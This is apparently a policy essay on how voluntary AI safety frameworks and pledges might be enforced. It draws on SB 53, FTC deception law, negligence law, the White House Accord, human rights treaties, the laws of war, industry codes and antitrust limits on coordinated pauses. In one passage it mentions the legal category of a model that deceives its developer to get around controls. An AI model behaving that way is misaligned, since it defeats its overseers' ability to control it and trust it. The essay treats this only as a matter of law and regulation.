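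OpenAI could have avoided the dispute by amending its framework before the release. Tyler Johnston, founder of The Midas Project, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets is". By his account, the law lets a company choose its own plan and change it as needed, as long as it doesn't violate the plan or lie about it.

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 exposed a different gap, in the incidents SB 53 requires developers to report. The law recognises four kinds of critical safety incident. Three require actual harm, such as a death, an injury or a realised catastrophe. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke it. A break-in that injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage would be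 reportable only under the fourth, and lawyers could dispute whether it qualifies. Officials pursued the matter by other means, with fifteen states demanding transparency and accountability from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

### Employees who report a breach

An employee who thought a launch broke the company's framework used to need allies, because one person's objection was easy to ignore. SB 53 protects some employees who go to the government instead. A developer may not punish a "covered employee" for telling the attorney general or a federal authority about a violation of the law, which includes a failure to follow the framework. The same protection applies if the employee has reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the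 public from a catastrophic risk. One well-informed employee can therefore alert an official who can sue, without first finding out whether colleagues agree.

The law also requires large developers to have an anonymous internal reporting channel, as Anthropic's RSP already did. The company must update the employee who made a report monthly on its investigation and share reports with its directors and officers every quarter, except any who are accused. If an employee sues over retaliation and shows that the report contributed to it, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the report. A judge can order temporary relief while the case continues.

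The protection covers only staff whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who discovers a breach by chance must rely on California's general whistleblower law. It also covers only reports to the attorney general, federal authorities, the employee's own superiors, and colleagues with the authority to investigate or correct the problem.

The list does not include outside evaluators, so these provisions might not help Balesni and Korbak, even if they are right about why OpenAI dismissed them. The omission is odd because developers are now inviting evaluators in to check whether they keep their commitments, although legislators wrote the list a year before those programmes began.

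AGORA's text also requires the attorney general to publish anonymised, combined information about employees' reports each year from January 2027, while the individual reports stay confidential. If the summaries include the number of reports, staff who have kept quiet may learn that others have come forward.

### When a broken promise is deception

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer-protection law, can act on a false safety claim without an AI statute. A claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning it could affect what they buy or do. *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren’t “Just Voluntary”* (2023), published four days after the first White House signing, argues that the FTC could enforce those commitments on this basis. Company leaders had affirmed them in public, and some of the companies had repeated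 them on their websites.

The closest precedents concern privacy. Companies that wanted to move Europeans' personal data to the United States could join programmes called Safe Harbor and, later, Privacy Shield. Joining was voluntary, but the FTC brought numerous cases against companies that falsely claimed to comply. It has also challenged companies' claims that they followed the advertising industry's own rules.

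Vague wording protects a company less against the FTC than against a rival or a critic. The FTC considers the overall impression a statement leaves on an ordinary consumer, including what it implies. In July 2026 it applied similar reasoning to AI in a proposed policy on companies that steer their models' answers towards undisclosed goals. *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation* (DiResta, 2026) explains that a company can avoid deceiving people by disclosing what it does, but not if it hides the disclosure in fine print. By that logic, an escape clause in a footnote might not correct the impression that a company has promised to stop.

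But the FTC would have to show that the promise mattered to consumers, and few people read a developer's capability thresholds before choosing a chatbot. The FTC would have stronger evidence if a bank had bought access to a model because of the developer's security claims. It is also easier to prove that a company made a false claim about the present, such as that outsiders had tested a model, than that it never meant to keep a promise.

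Recent cases show the remedies the FTC can obtain. It alleged that an American media company sold an advertising service by falsely claiming that AI listened to people's conversations through their devices. The proposed order would require the company to pay $880,000 and ban it from making such claims. Air AI, a group of companies, agreed to an $18 million judgment over unsupported promises of income and refunds. Every AI case DiResta describes is about a product's features, its misuse or the money it would earn, and none is about a safety framework.

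The federal government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directs the FTC to review earlier investigations and orders and to change those that unduly burden innovation. The FTC has since cancelled an order against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake reviews, because the possibility of misuse did not make the tool illegal. A case over a false safety claim would fit the FTC's current approach better, because it would target the company's statements rather than its technology. The FTC's 2026 probe of AI companies could become the first test of this if it extends to their safety promises.

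State officials have similar powers and are already using them. On 1 June 2026, Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI and Altman for deceptive practices, negligence and fraudulent misrepresentation, among other claims. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports that the state wants damages, a court order, the surrender of profits, and up to $10,000 for each violation. At that rate, 100 violations would equal California's maximum penalty for a single breach of SB 53, and a product with millions of users could produce many more. The claims in the Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* are about ChatGPT's dangers to the public, including children, but a win for Florida would still show other states that a judge will treat a company's safety statements as claims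 it must be able to support.

Officials can also turn a promise into a duty when a company needs something from them. OpenAI needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware to allow its change from a company under a non-profit's control to a public benefit corporation. They obtained 20 concessions in return, according to Not For Private Gain's *Sept. 2026 Update* (2026). The most important, in that group's view, requires directors to consider only OpenAI's mission of benefiting humanity in safety and security decisions. Few developers will need a favour this large, so officials cannot count on repeating the bargain.

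### Industry practice as a standard of care

A person harmed by an AI model can sue the developer for negligence. They must show that the developer owed them reasonable care, failed to provide it, and so caused the harm. Judges and juries often decide what is reasonable by asking what similar companies do. If most developers test for a known danger before release, a developer that skips the test will find it harder to argue that it was careful.

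Wildeford argues in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* that voluntary commitments can become the basis of liability even if the practice is not universal, as long as it is common and experts generally agree that it is a good response to the risk. He draws on work by van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, who consider three situations in which a developer might be liable: it carelessly builds a model that creates a destructive computer worm, its model pursues a goal in harmful ways, or it fails to take reasonable precautions against people who misuse the model.

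A company that never signed a voluntary commitment could still lose a negligence case because its competitors had adopted better safeguards. Private parties can bring these cases, so enforcement doesn't depend on an attorney general's priorities. The California and New York statutes leave negligence law in place, since they add to other legal duties without replacing them. However, New York specifies that a violation of the RAISE Act does not in itself give anyone a right to sue.

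The standard can also fall. At the end of 2025, METR found that eight of twelve frameworks included conditions for halting development. If companies now remove those conditions, a developer that continues without adequate safeguards will be following industry practice. But following industry practice isn't always a defence. In 1932, an American appeals court held the owner of two tugboats liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Most tug operators did not supply radios either, but the court held that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

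A promise can matter more directly under the doctrine of negligent undertaking. Someone who takes on a task to protect others may have to do it with reasonable care, even if they had no duty to begin it, particularly if others relied on them. A plaintiff might argue that a developer took on such a task when it promised to monitor for weapons-related questions. Tech Justice Law Project's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), filed in San Francisco, includes a claim for negligent undertaking alongside claims of defective design, failure to warn and unfair competition. How the court treats that claim could show how far a company's safety efforts can be used against it.

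Like securities law, that possibility gives developers a reason to promise little. Negligence law is also poorly suited to the worst risks. A court acts after the harm, it can't collect more than the company and its insurers have, and a plaintiff may struggle to prove that a particular model changed the outcome of an attack. Negligence law will probably do more to spread ordinary precautions than to enforce a promise to pause.

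### The White House Accord

The White House Accord of September 2026 has no statute behind it. Under it, each of the six signatories should have four layers of control, as Infosecurity Magazine describes:

- internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release, including for cyber, biological and chemical risks;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds;
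- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment of the controls;
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them and makes sure the company acts.

The Accord's design resembles the way large companies check their accounts. It also addresses weaknesses that the Future of Life Institute's reviewers had found, such as the lack of formal audits at Google DeepMind and Meta. But the Accord has no penalties and creates no new legal requirements. President Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

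The administration's AI task force formally adopted a charter in October, according to Gold (2026) in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*. The task force met the companies on 3 December and set dates, which CNA reports in *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. SpaceX attended as the owner of xAI.

| Date | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor |
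| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for controls that stop models from accessing systems in unexpected ways |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for their controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

These milestones make the Accord easier to use. Anyone can check on 1 January whether Meta has named an auditor, if it makes the appointment public, whereas nobody could have said when a company had fallen behind on the September text. The last promise is weaker than the others because the companies only "will aim" to hold the meeting, according to the White House wording quoted by Reuters.

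Companies will hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards are due, and their board committees are supposed to review compliance by the day the standards are due. The first reviews may therefore show that a company has set up a team and a committee, but not much about whether its controls work. Each company also sets its own standards, so an auditor could approve two companies with very different protections.

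The Accord now does fairly well on Floridi's test of whether soft law leads to binding rules. It has named parties, specific tasks, dates and some monitoring, but it still lacks a timetable for replacing it with a law. According to the text, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into laws or regulations, but nobody is committed to doing so.

The Accord could acquire legal force without further action by Congress. If a company falsely announces that an independent auditor has confirmed its controls, the FTC could treat the announcement as it treated false claims about Privacy Shield. California and New York also require large developers to describe in their frameworks how they incorporate national standards and the industry's agreed best practices. The Accord's signatories have agreed to meet regularly to establish such practices. If they succeed, large developers will have to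 address those practices in frameworks they are legally bound to follow.

### Whether pledges prepare the way for law

Wildeford compares AI to early aviation, where airlines voluntarily adopted safety practices and technical standards through their associations, and these later became the foundation of federal rules. He thinks good rules for a new technology are hard to write in advance, so a voluntary trial gives legislators evidence that a rule is workable. The findings in SB 53 and the RAISE Act support his view, since both legislatures began from what companies were already doing.

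The history of the two laws also shows that little else became law. Newsom vetoed SB 1047, and New York removed its bar on unreasonably risky models and cut its penalties by nine-tenths. Karnofsky has similarly concluded that legislators readily write existing practice into law, but not ambitious safeguards. If he is right, developers have considerable influence over what the law can require, because a safeguard is more likely to become law once several of them use it. In that case, Anthropic's withdrawal of its promise to pause affects legislation as well as rivals. A legislator who wants to require pauses can no longer cite the company with the best-known framework as proof that a developer can accept such a rule.

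Critics say that pledges also remove the pressure to legislate, because politicians can point to them as evidence that someone is dealing with the problem. Companies may then withdraw the pledges once public attention moves on. Wildeford gives the example of Google, which pledged in 2018, after employee protests, not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance. It dropped that commitment in 2025, citing competition and a more complicated world.

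He also doubts there is enough time for voluntary AI practices to become rules gradually, as practices in aviation did over decades. Pennsylvania passed its first dam safety law after a dam collapsed in 1911 and killed 78 people, but a large enough AI disaster might leave no chance to learn from it. He concludes that voluntary commitments are a good start and that governments will soon need stronger measures.

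State laws are evidence against the critics. The White House and Seoul commitments did not stop California or New York from legislating, and the frameworks that companies wrote partly to honour those commitments gave legislators something to copy. The critics have a stronger case at the federal level. The companies meant their 2023 promises to last until regulations replaced them, yet in 2026 the federal government responded to a series of AI break-ins with another voluntary text, the Accord. Duball writes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the United States will stick to self-regulation for major developers. But Trump had resisted new AI safety rules before the companies signed the Accord, so there might have been no federal law even without it.

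A federal law could also weaken what the states have done, because SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it. The Accord is not a law and cannot have that effect, but a statute based on it might if Congress barred states from adding their own rules. Anthropic has proposed a federal law that would require large developers to publish a framework and make it illegal to lie about complying with it. The main points the company lists do not include a duty to comply. Under a law with only those points, a developer could break its own framework without penalty as long as it was honest about it.

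## What treaties and industry codes achieved when they were not kept

The oldest AI commitments date from 2023, so nobody knows what happens to such texts over decades when signatories keep only part of them. Governments have been making and breaking promises to one another for much longer. Human rights treaties are a close comparison because they have so little enforcement behind them. A government that tortures its own citizens does no direct harm to other countries, so they have little reason to retaliate, and no market punishes it, as Hathaway (2002) points out in *Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?*

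### Human rights treaties

Hathaway compared 166 countries over nearly 40 years in five areas: genocide, torture, fair trials, civil liberties and women's representation in politics. For torture, a researcher read the US State Department's annual reports from 1985 to 1998 and scored each country from 1 (little or no torture) to 5 (widespread torture). A second researcher rescored a fifth of the cases and mostly agreed.

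The table compares years in which countries had ratified (formally joined) a treaty with years in which they had not. Lower figures are better.

| Treaty | Measure | Ratified | Not ratified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genocide Convention | Genocide, 0 to 5 | 0.074 | 0.093 |
| Convention against Torture | Torture, 1 to 5 | 2.70 | 2.76 |
| Covenant on Civil and Political Rights | Unfair trials, 1 to 4 | 2.15 | 2.42 |
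| Covenant on Civil and Political Rights | Limits on civil liberties, 1 to 7 | 3.77 | 4.66 |
| Convention on the Political Rights of Women | Men in the legislature | 91% | 93% |
| American torture convention | Torture, 1 to 5 | 3.26 | 2.96 |
| African Charter on Human Rights | Torture, 1 to 5 | 2.99 | 2.65 |

Countries that had joined the worldwide treaties had better records on average, but for torture the difference was tiny. Members of the two regional treaties tortured more than non-member countries in the same regions. Some of the worst offenders were also treaty members. Among countries with 64,000 to 128,000 reported acts of genocide, 47% had ratified the Genocide Convention, about the same share as among countries with no reported acts.

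Averages like these cannot show what a treaty changed, because a rich, peaceful democracy may both join treaties and treat its citizens well. Hathaway therefore controlled for wealth, democracy, war, population, the previous year's score and several other factors. She found no treaty whose members reliably behaved better than she would otherwise expect, and several whose members behaved worse. The evidence of harm is less solid than the evidence of no benefit, because it depended on whether she also controlled for lasting differences between countries. Members of the Convention against Torture did significantly worse only without those controls, and members of the Genocide Convention only with them.

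Full democracies were a partial exception. Those that joined the women's rights convention had fewer men in the legislature than expected, and joining the Genocide Convention was also associated with a better record. But full democracies that joined the Convention against Torture had worse torture scores than expected, and most of the favorable results disappeared when Hathaway included less complete democracies.

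Hathaway explains the pattern by noting that a treaty lets a government declare a position as well as accept a duty. If other countries reward the declaration and few people check what happens next, a government under pressure to stop torture can sign a treaty instead of stopping it. Critics of AI pledges worry about the same thing. Hathaway's results are consistent with this explanation, but she did not measure whether pressure on a government fell after it signed.

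### Easy and demanding promises

Countries that join the Convention against Torture can also accept its Article 21, which lets other members file complaints against them. The next table shows how many countries with a democracy score of at least 6 out of 10 joined the convention and how many accepted Article 21.

| Torture score | Ratified the convention | Accepted Article 21 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (least torture) | 49% | 42% |
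| 2 | 60% | 33% |
| 3 | 47% | 18% |
| 4 | 40% | 8% |
| 5 (most torture) | 51% | 2% |

Ratifying the convention was almost no indication of whether a country tortured people, because countries with the worst score ratified about as often as those with the best. Hafner-Burton, Tsutsui and Meyer argue in *International Human Rights Law and the Politics of Legitimation* that abusive governments join because it is an easy way to show commitment to international norms. Article 21 made joining more demanding, and countries with the best score accepted it about 20 times as often as those with the worst.

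Yet once Hathaway allowed for other factors, countries that had accepted Article 21 treated prisoners no better than she would have expected without it. The article seems to have distinguished between countries without changing how they treated prisoners. That distinction can still help with coordination. If only careful developers let in outside evaluators who are free to publish, a rival can reasonably raise its estimate of p when a company lets them in, even if the evaluators never change any of that company's decisions.

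### Activists and empty promises

A broken treaty may still help people who want to hold a government to it. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui (2005), in *Human Rights in a Globalizing World*, call this the "paradox of empty promises". Governments sign treaties they do not intend to keep, but in doing so they help establish standards that activists can later use against them.

The study tested the idea on 153 countries between 1976 and 1999. It scored each country's use of murder, torture, forced disappearance and political imprisonment on a five-level scale. It also counted how many of six main UN treaties the country had ratified and how many international non-governmental organisations its citizens belonged to. It then used 2,058 yearly observations to estimate the chance that an otherwise average country practised "widespread" repression, the middle level of the scale.

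| Type of government and links to international organisations | No treaties | Six treaties |
|---|---|---|
| Democracy, no links | 21% | 33% |
| Democracy, strong links | 14% | 26% |
| Autocracy, no links | 32% | 46% |
| Autocracy, strong links | 24% | 37% |

Countries with strong links were seven to nine percentage points less likely to have widespread repression. Countries that had joined all six treaties were 12 to 14 points more likely to have it, so a country with strong links and six treaties was more likely to have widespread repression than one with neither. The treaties may not have caused this difference. When Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui accounted for changes that affected all countries in the same year, the estimated effect of each treaty fell by half and was no longer statistically significant, but the benefit of links remained.

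The study supports the paradox less than it first appears to. The model behind these figures gives links the same underlying effect whether or not a country has signed a treaty, so it cannot show whether activists achieve more against a government that has made a promise. That part of the argument matters most for AI frameworks. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui also describe their results as "astonishingly consistent" across democracies and autocracies, but the model gives treaties the same underlying effect in both. Hathaway let the effect differ for full democracies and sometimes found that it did, which probably explains part of the disagreement between the two studies.

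In individual cases, activists have used a government's own promise against it. The best comparison with AI commitments is the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, a non-binding political declaration. The Soviet Union, its allies and Western governments signed it, promising to respect human rights. Daniel Thomas, whose research Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui cite, argues that the socialist governments' commitment was empty but that activists used it to press for political change. In Czechoslovakia, the dissidents who wrote Charter 77 appealed to human rights agreements that their government had signed. They did not need to persuade the government that the standard was right, because it had already accepted the standard publicly.

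Such cases cannot show how often this happens, since researchers are more likely to write about promises that mattered than about forgotten ones. In *Mobilizing for Human Rights* (2009), the political scientist Beth Simmons argues that treaties work mainly through people inside the country, who use them to put an issue on the political agenda, win court cases and organise protests. She finds the largest effects in countries that are neither stable democracies nor stable dictatorships. Citizens of a stable democracy usually have other ways to protect their rights, and citizens of a harsh dictatorship cannot safely sue or protest. If she is right, an average over all countries will hide most of the effect.

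### What comparisons with non-members miss

Countries that join treaties may also look worse because they attract more attention. If journalists and diplomats examine a country more closely after it ratifies, they will find more abuses even if its conduct hasn't changed. Publishing a safety framework can similarly make an AI company look worse than a developer without one. The Midas Project could accuse OpenAI of breaking its framework only because OpenAI had published one.

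Hathaway thinks closer scrutiny is unlikely to explain her results, because the State Department seemed to go easier on countries that had just ratified. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui tested for closer scrutiny by counting the words on torture in the State Department's reports on 15 randomly chosen countries, before and after each joined the Convention against Torture. They concluded that ratification had not led to more reporting.

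Their own figures make that conclusion doubtful. For the 14 countries that had joined, the average section grew from about 256 words three years before ratification to 551 three years after, and it grew for 11 of them. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui suggest that reports are longer when repression is worse, but only four of the 14 had a worse score by then. Reports may simply have been getting longer for every country. Without a comparison group of countries that had not joined, the test cannot separate that trend from an effect of ratification, so closer scrutiny could still account for some of the apparent harm.

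Simmons's *Treaty Compliance and Violation* (2009) also warns that comparing members with non-members may understate what a treaty does, because countries that never join can still adopt its standards. If a treaty against torture leads both members and non-members to change their police training, the gap between them will stay the same and the treaty will seem to have failed. Such a comparison would also understate the effect of a safety framework if rival developers copied it without signing.

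### Promises between enemies

A state at war can usually retaliate when its enemy breaks a promise, which makes the laws of war more like an agreement between rival developers. Morrow (2009), in *The Laws of War as an International Institution*, treats these laws as a written record of what each side expects the other to do. This idea is close to the focal-point theory and, like it, works only if a state is better off showing restraint when its enemy does.

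Morrow and Jo (2006) scored how well states followed the laws of war on nine issues, such as the treatment of prisoners and civilians. They gave each state a separate score for each enemy, because a country may treat one opponent's prisoners well and another's badly. According to New Rambler Review's *Gaming the Laws of War*, the data run from the Boxer Rebellion to the Gulf War of 1991. When both sides had ratified the relevant treaty, they were more likely to show restraint, and also more likely to answer one violation with another.

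Treaties on the conduct of war still shaped behaviour after someone had broken them. Morrow and Jo found that these treaties strengthened tit-for-tat between warring states by making clear which acts were violations. Morrow (2014) expects some breaches in any case, because a state may see a military advantage in breaking a rule and soldiers may break it without orders. The threat of retaliation can keep such breaches from becoming widespread, but when the threat fails, the people who suffer are often prisoners or civilians who had no part in the original breach.

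Retaliation is especially dangerous when the two sides disagree about who broke the rules. Morrow opens with the execution of 17 captured American airmen at Fukuoka on 15 August 1945, after Japan's emperor had announced the surrender. American bombers had destroyed 22% of the city's buildings in June, and the officers responsible for the executions acted under a 1942 Japanese law that treated air raids on Japan as violations of international law. After the war, a military commission convicted Japanese officers of murdering prisoners of war.

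Morrow found that compliance with the laws of war differs greatly between issues. States have generally kept the rules on chemical weapons, have often broken those on targeting civilians, and have a mixed record on prisoners. His 2014 book, *Order within Anarchy*, also ranks the treatment of civilians as the issue with the worst average compliance. *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?* finds that compliance is lower where individuals have more opportunity to commit violations. A soldier can shoot a prisoner on impulse but can hardly begin a gas attack alone, so a government whose troops are gassed can be fairly sure that enemy commanders approved the attack. It can be less sure of this when a prisoner is killed.

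By the same reasoning, a promise not to release a model should be easier to police than a promise to guard its weights. A company's leaders decide whether to release a model, and a release is public, but one careless engineer can weaken security without anyone outside the company knowing.

Morrow also finds that democracies are more likely to comply if they have ratified, while ratification makes no difference to how other states behave. He thinks a democracy that ratifies is signalling that it means to keep the rules. As with Article 21, part of the effect may therefore come from which states choose to commit.

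Valentino, Huth and Croco (2006), however, found that international law did little to restrain how states treated civilians in war. This conflicts less with Morrow's work than it seems to, because he also found the worst record on that issue. In *James Morrow, Order Within Anarchy*, Posner is more sceptical about why states comply. He argues that they follow the law when retaliation would cost them more than they could gain from a temporary violation, and may ignore it if it puts them or their enemy at a disadvantage. On this account, a treaty can help states that already want restraint but cannot persuade the others to want it. Posner agrees that unclear rules can destroy cooperation that would benefit both sides, but adds that it is hard to make rules precise in advance.

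In *The Laws of War and Public Opinion*, Chilton thinks studies of past wars have reached their limits, partly because they keep producing conflicting results. He ran a survey experiment to test whether public opinion creates pressure to comply with the laws of war. The results gave qualified support to the view that democracies may comply when they expect the enemy to do the same.

### Pledges in the laboratory

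Researchers cannot choose who signs a real treaty, but they can in an experiment. *An Experimental Investigation into 'Pledge and Review' in Climate Negotiations* (Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg, 2016) tested the approach of the Paris climate agreement, in which each country announces what it will do and others then examine its progress. In the experiment, groups set a shared target, and each member pledged an amount and then decided how much to contribute. Only some groups had a review.

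The review made people promise more but had little effect on what they gave. Since the experimenters decided which groups had a review, the result cannot be due to more generous people choosing to face one. It fits Hathaway's view that people who expect to be judged on their position will improve that first. But the players did not answer to activists, customers or courts, so the experiment tests only whether a review by the people involved is enough.

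An AI company that expects a public grade for its framework could likewise improve the framework without changing its safeguards. Improvements in published frameworks would then be poor evidence that models had become safer.

### Chemical plants and nuclear plants

Companies have made similar promises to protect an industry's reputation. After a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, the American chemical industry's trade association adopted a programme called Responsible Care. Members promised to follow codes of practice on matters such as pollution and emergency planning. In its early years, the programme had no outside audits and no real penalty for members that ignored it.

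Andrew King and Michael Lenox studied those years in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), using the toxic emissions data that American factories must report to the government. Members of Responsible Care did not reduce their emissions faster than other chemical companies. A company with a poor record could join and benefit from the programme's reputation without changing its practices. King and Lenox conclude that self-regulation is difficult without explicit sanctions.

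Anyone could look up a member's emissions, but a critic could not use those figures to prove a breach, because the codes mostly covered how companies managed their plants and did not limit what they could emit. Many AI frameworks have the same weakness. They commit a company to a process for assessing risk but let the company judge the result itself. The chemical association later required its members to have outside auditors certify their management systems.

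American nuclear companies did more to enforce their promises. They founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island. The institute sends teams, including staff from other companies, to inspect and grade each plant. The grades are confidential, but the companies' chief executives learn how their plants compare with others. In 1987 the federal regulator shut down the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where operators had been sleeping on duty. The institute's president then criticised the owner's management in a letter to its board, and the company's top executives soon left.

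The political scientist Joseph Rees called his 1994 book about the institute *Hostages of Each Other*, because every company feared that an accident at one plant could turn the public against them all. Well-run companies therefore had a selfish reason to put pressure on badly run ones. Peer pressure alone might have achieved much less, because the institute also had a powerful regulator behind it, and Peach Bottom's owner had already lost the use of its plant when the letter arrived.

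### When a broken promise still had force

In the more successful cases, someone could recognise a breach and had a reason to act on it. Another example is Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's rules. Countries that accept it promise not to restrict certain international payments, and Simmons found that accepting it made them significantly less likely to do so. Hathaway contrasts this with her own results. Information about compliance with Article VIII is readily available, and a government that breaks its promise risks driving away international business, a risk that torturers don't face to a comparable degree.

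The people who can respond to a broken promise need to know it has been broken, but the public does not always need to. The nuclear institute keeps its grades confidential, but the people who see them run competing companies and can put pressure on one another. Public emissions figures did less for Responsible Care because they did not show which companies had broken the codes, and nobody was responsible for punishing those that had.

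Those people also need to be organised. A single prisoner can do little with a treaty his government has signed, but a network of activists can publicise his case abroad and a lawyer may be able to take it to court. The activists in Eastern Europe needed years of work and contacts in other countries, as well as a public Helsinki text. This may be why links to international organisations were associated with less repression when signing treaties was not.

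When parties deal with each other repeatedly, one that is wronged has a chance to respond. Armies that expect to keep capturing each other's soldiers have a reason to feed their prisoners, and nuclear companies will inspect one another for as long as they run plants. Chemical companies also met year after year in the same association, but this was not enough because they had no agreed way to identify and punish members that fell short.

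No study has varied these conditions one at a time, so their relative importance is unclear. They also tend to occur together, since people are more likely to organise around a promise when they can see others breaking it. The evidence is strongest for promises that were easy to make, hard to check and of little concern to anyone able to punish a breach. Researchers have repeatedly failed to find that making such promises improved behaviour.

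## Why companies are harder to hold to shared commitments than states

Governments made most of the commitments that kept some force after someone broke them. A government usually outlasts the people who sign for it, needs other countries' consent to rewrite a treaty, and answers to no higher authority. An AI company can rewrite its framework at a board meeting and can have a new owner within a year. Its government can also punish it for keeping a commitment, and customers can sue it if it makes a joint commitment with a competitor.

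### Changing the text and judging the result

A country normally needs the other members' agreement to change a treaty. It can withdraw or interpret the text in its own favour, but neither changes the text for the other members. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty also requires a country to give three months' notice and explain its reasons before withdrawing.

Anthropic can amend its Responsible Scaling Policy with its board's approval and without its rivals' consent. It can publish the new version on the day it takes effect, so a rival that had planned around the old text might get no warning. Anthropic's own chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer usually decide whether an assessment of its risks is good enough.

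A company's position can also shift without any change to its framework. In mid-2026 Anthropic wrote that it expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same (Felstead, 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*). In November Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" (2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). The statements are compatible, because Anthropic might join a pause that it neither expects nor wants, but a rival considering whether to propose one would have reason to doubt that Anthropic would join. In the same essay Amodei announced several voluntary measures, which he presented as experiments, not permanent commitments (Diario TI, *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*).

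Longer notice would solve part of this problem. If developers promised to wait 90 days before weakening a threshold, rivals could rely on the threshold for at least that long.

Governments often judge their own adherence too, and outsiders may find a company easier to inspect than a country. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* points out that the 1963 nuclear test ban left out underground tests because other countries could not detect them from a distance. Outsiders also cannot see how fast AI is improving itself, since a data centre training a new model looks just like one answering users' questions. An evaluator inside the company could tell the difference. Anthropic has promised outside evaluators a desk and a laptop, which few governments would give foreign inspectors in their weapons laboratories.

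### New owners and departing teams

A country's treaties normally stay in force when its government changes. A company's contracts usually survive a sale too, but a voluntary commitment is rarely a contract, so a new owner may be free to drop it. xAI signed the Seoul commitments in 2024 and now belongs to SpaceX. SpaceX attended the White House meeting on the Accord, so it has accepted that later text, though it did not have to.

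People can also leave a company and start a new one that isn't bound by its commitments. Amodei left OpenAI to found Anthropic, and nothing OpenAI had promised applied to the new company. Anthropic went on to write the first RSP, but a less careful team could leave a developer and promise nothing. The developer would still have a published framework, but perhaps nobody left who knew how to carry it out.

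These changes usually take months and attract attention, which gives officials time to respond. The attorneys general of California and Delaware used OpenAI's restructuring to obtain 20 concessions. At Anthropic, the founders' voting majority would make it hard for an outsider to take control without their support. Countries are not always steadier than companies, either, as the United States has left the Paris climate agreement twice.

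### When the government objects to a promise

A company can lose business for keeping a promise its government dislikes, whereas a state has no authority above it that can order it to break a treaty. The clearest example is Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of Defense over surveillance and autonomous weapons. When Anthropic kept to its limits on these uses, the department designated it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that an enemy might use to sabotage or spy on military systems.

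In the two-developer example, adding the safeguard put a developer at a disadvantage only if its rival skipped it. Here the disadvantage came from the customer, and any rival willing to sell without the limits could take the business. If every leading developer had insisted on the same limits, the department would have had no comparable supplier. Each developer's choice would then depend on how many others it expected to insist on the limits, which makes this a coordination problem.

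A joint refusal to sell could be illegal. In 1990 the Supreme Court ruled against lawyers in Washington, DC, who had together refused court-appointed cases until the city paid them more. A court might rule differently on companies that jointly refused to supply autonomous weapons and asked for no money, but their lawyers could not be sure.

Anthropic could challenge the designation in court, a remedy that a small country in a dispute with a powerful one often lacks, though the results so far have been mixed. The government objected to limits on how it could use the models, but it has asked for more testing and auditing in the Accord, so a developer that promises those has less to fear.

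### When the agreement itself may be illegal

Companies that agree to limit their products may break antitrust law, whereas governments can lawfully agree to limit their weapons. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act bans agreements that restrain trade. Felstead explains that courts weigh the benefits and harms of most agreements between competitors, but treat a few kinds as illegal whatever the reasons for them. The standard example is an agreement to limit output, which a joint pause in developing and releasing AI models closely resembles.

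Even if a court did weigh the reasons, it might not accept safety as one of them. An association of American engineers banned its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. In 1978 the Supreme Court called that argument a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act." Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient toward a pause prompted by a catastrophic risk, but no court has ruled on one.

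The legal risk depends on how developers design the pause. Alaga and Schuett propose in *Coordinated pausing* that a developer stop work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities. Other developers would then pause work on similar models until somebody has studied the danger and added safeguards. The scheme has four versions, and Felstead's analysis suggests that each carries a different level of risk.

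| Version | Why developers pause | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Public pressure on each company | Low, because the companies have not agreed on anything |
| Joint agreement | They have promised one another | High, because a court could condemn it outright |
| Shared auditor | Each has a contract with the same auditor | Lower than for a joint agreement, but one company's failed test still holds back its rivals' products |
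| Legal duty | The law requires it | Little, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy |

Felstead points out that features such as notification, verification and consequences for defectors would make a pause effective, but would also help prove that the companies had an agreement. Clear terms helped warring states recognise violations, but for companies they also provide evidence for a lawsuit.

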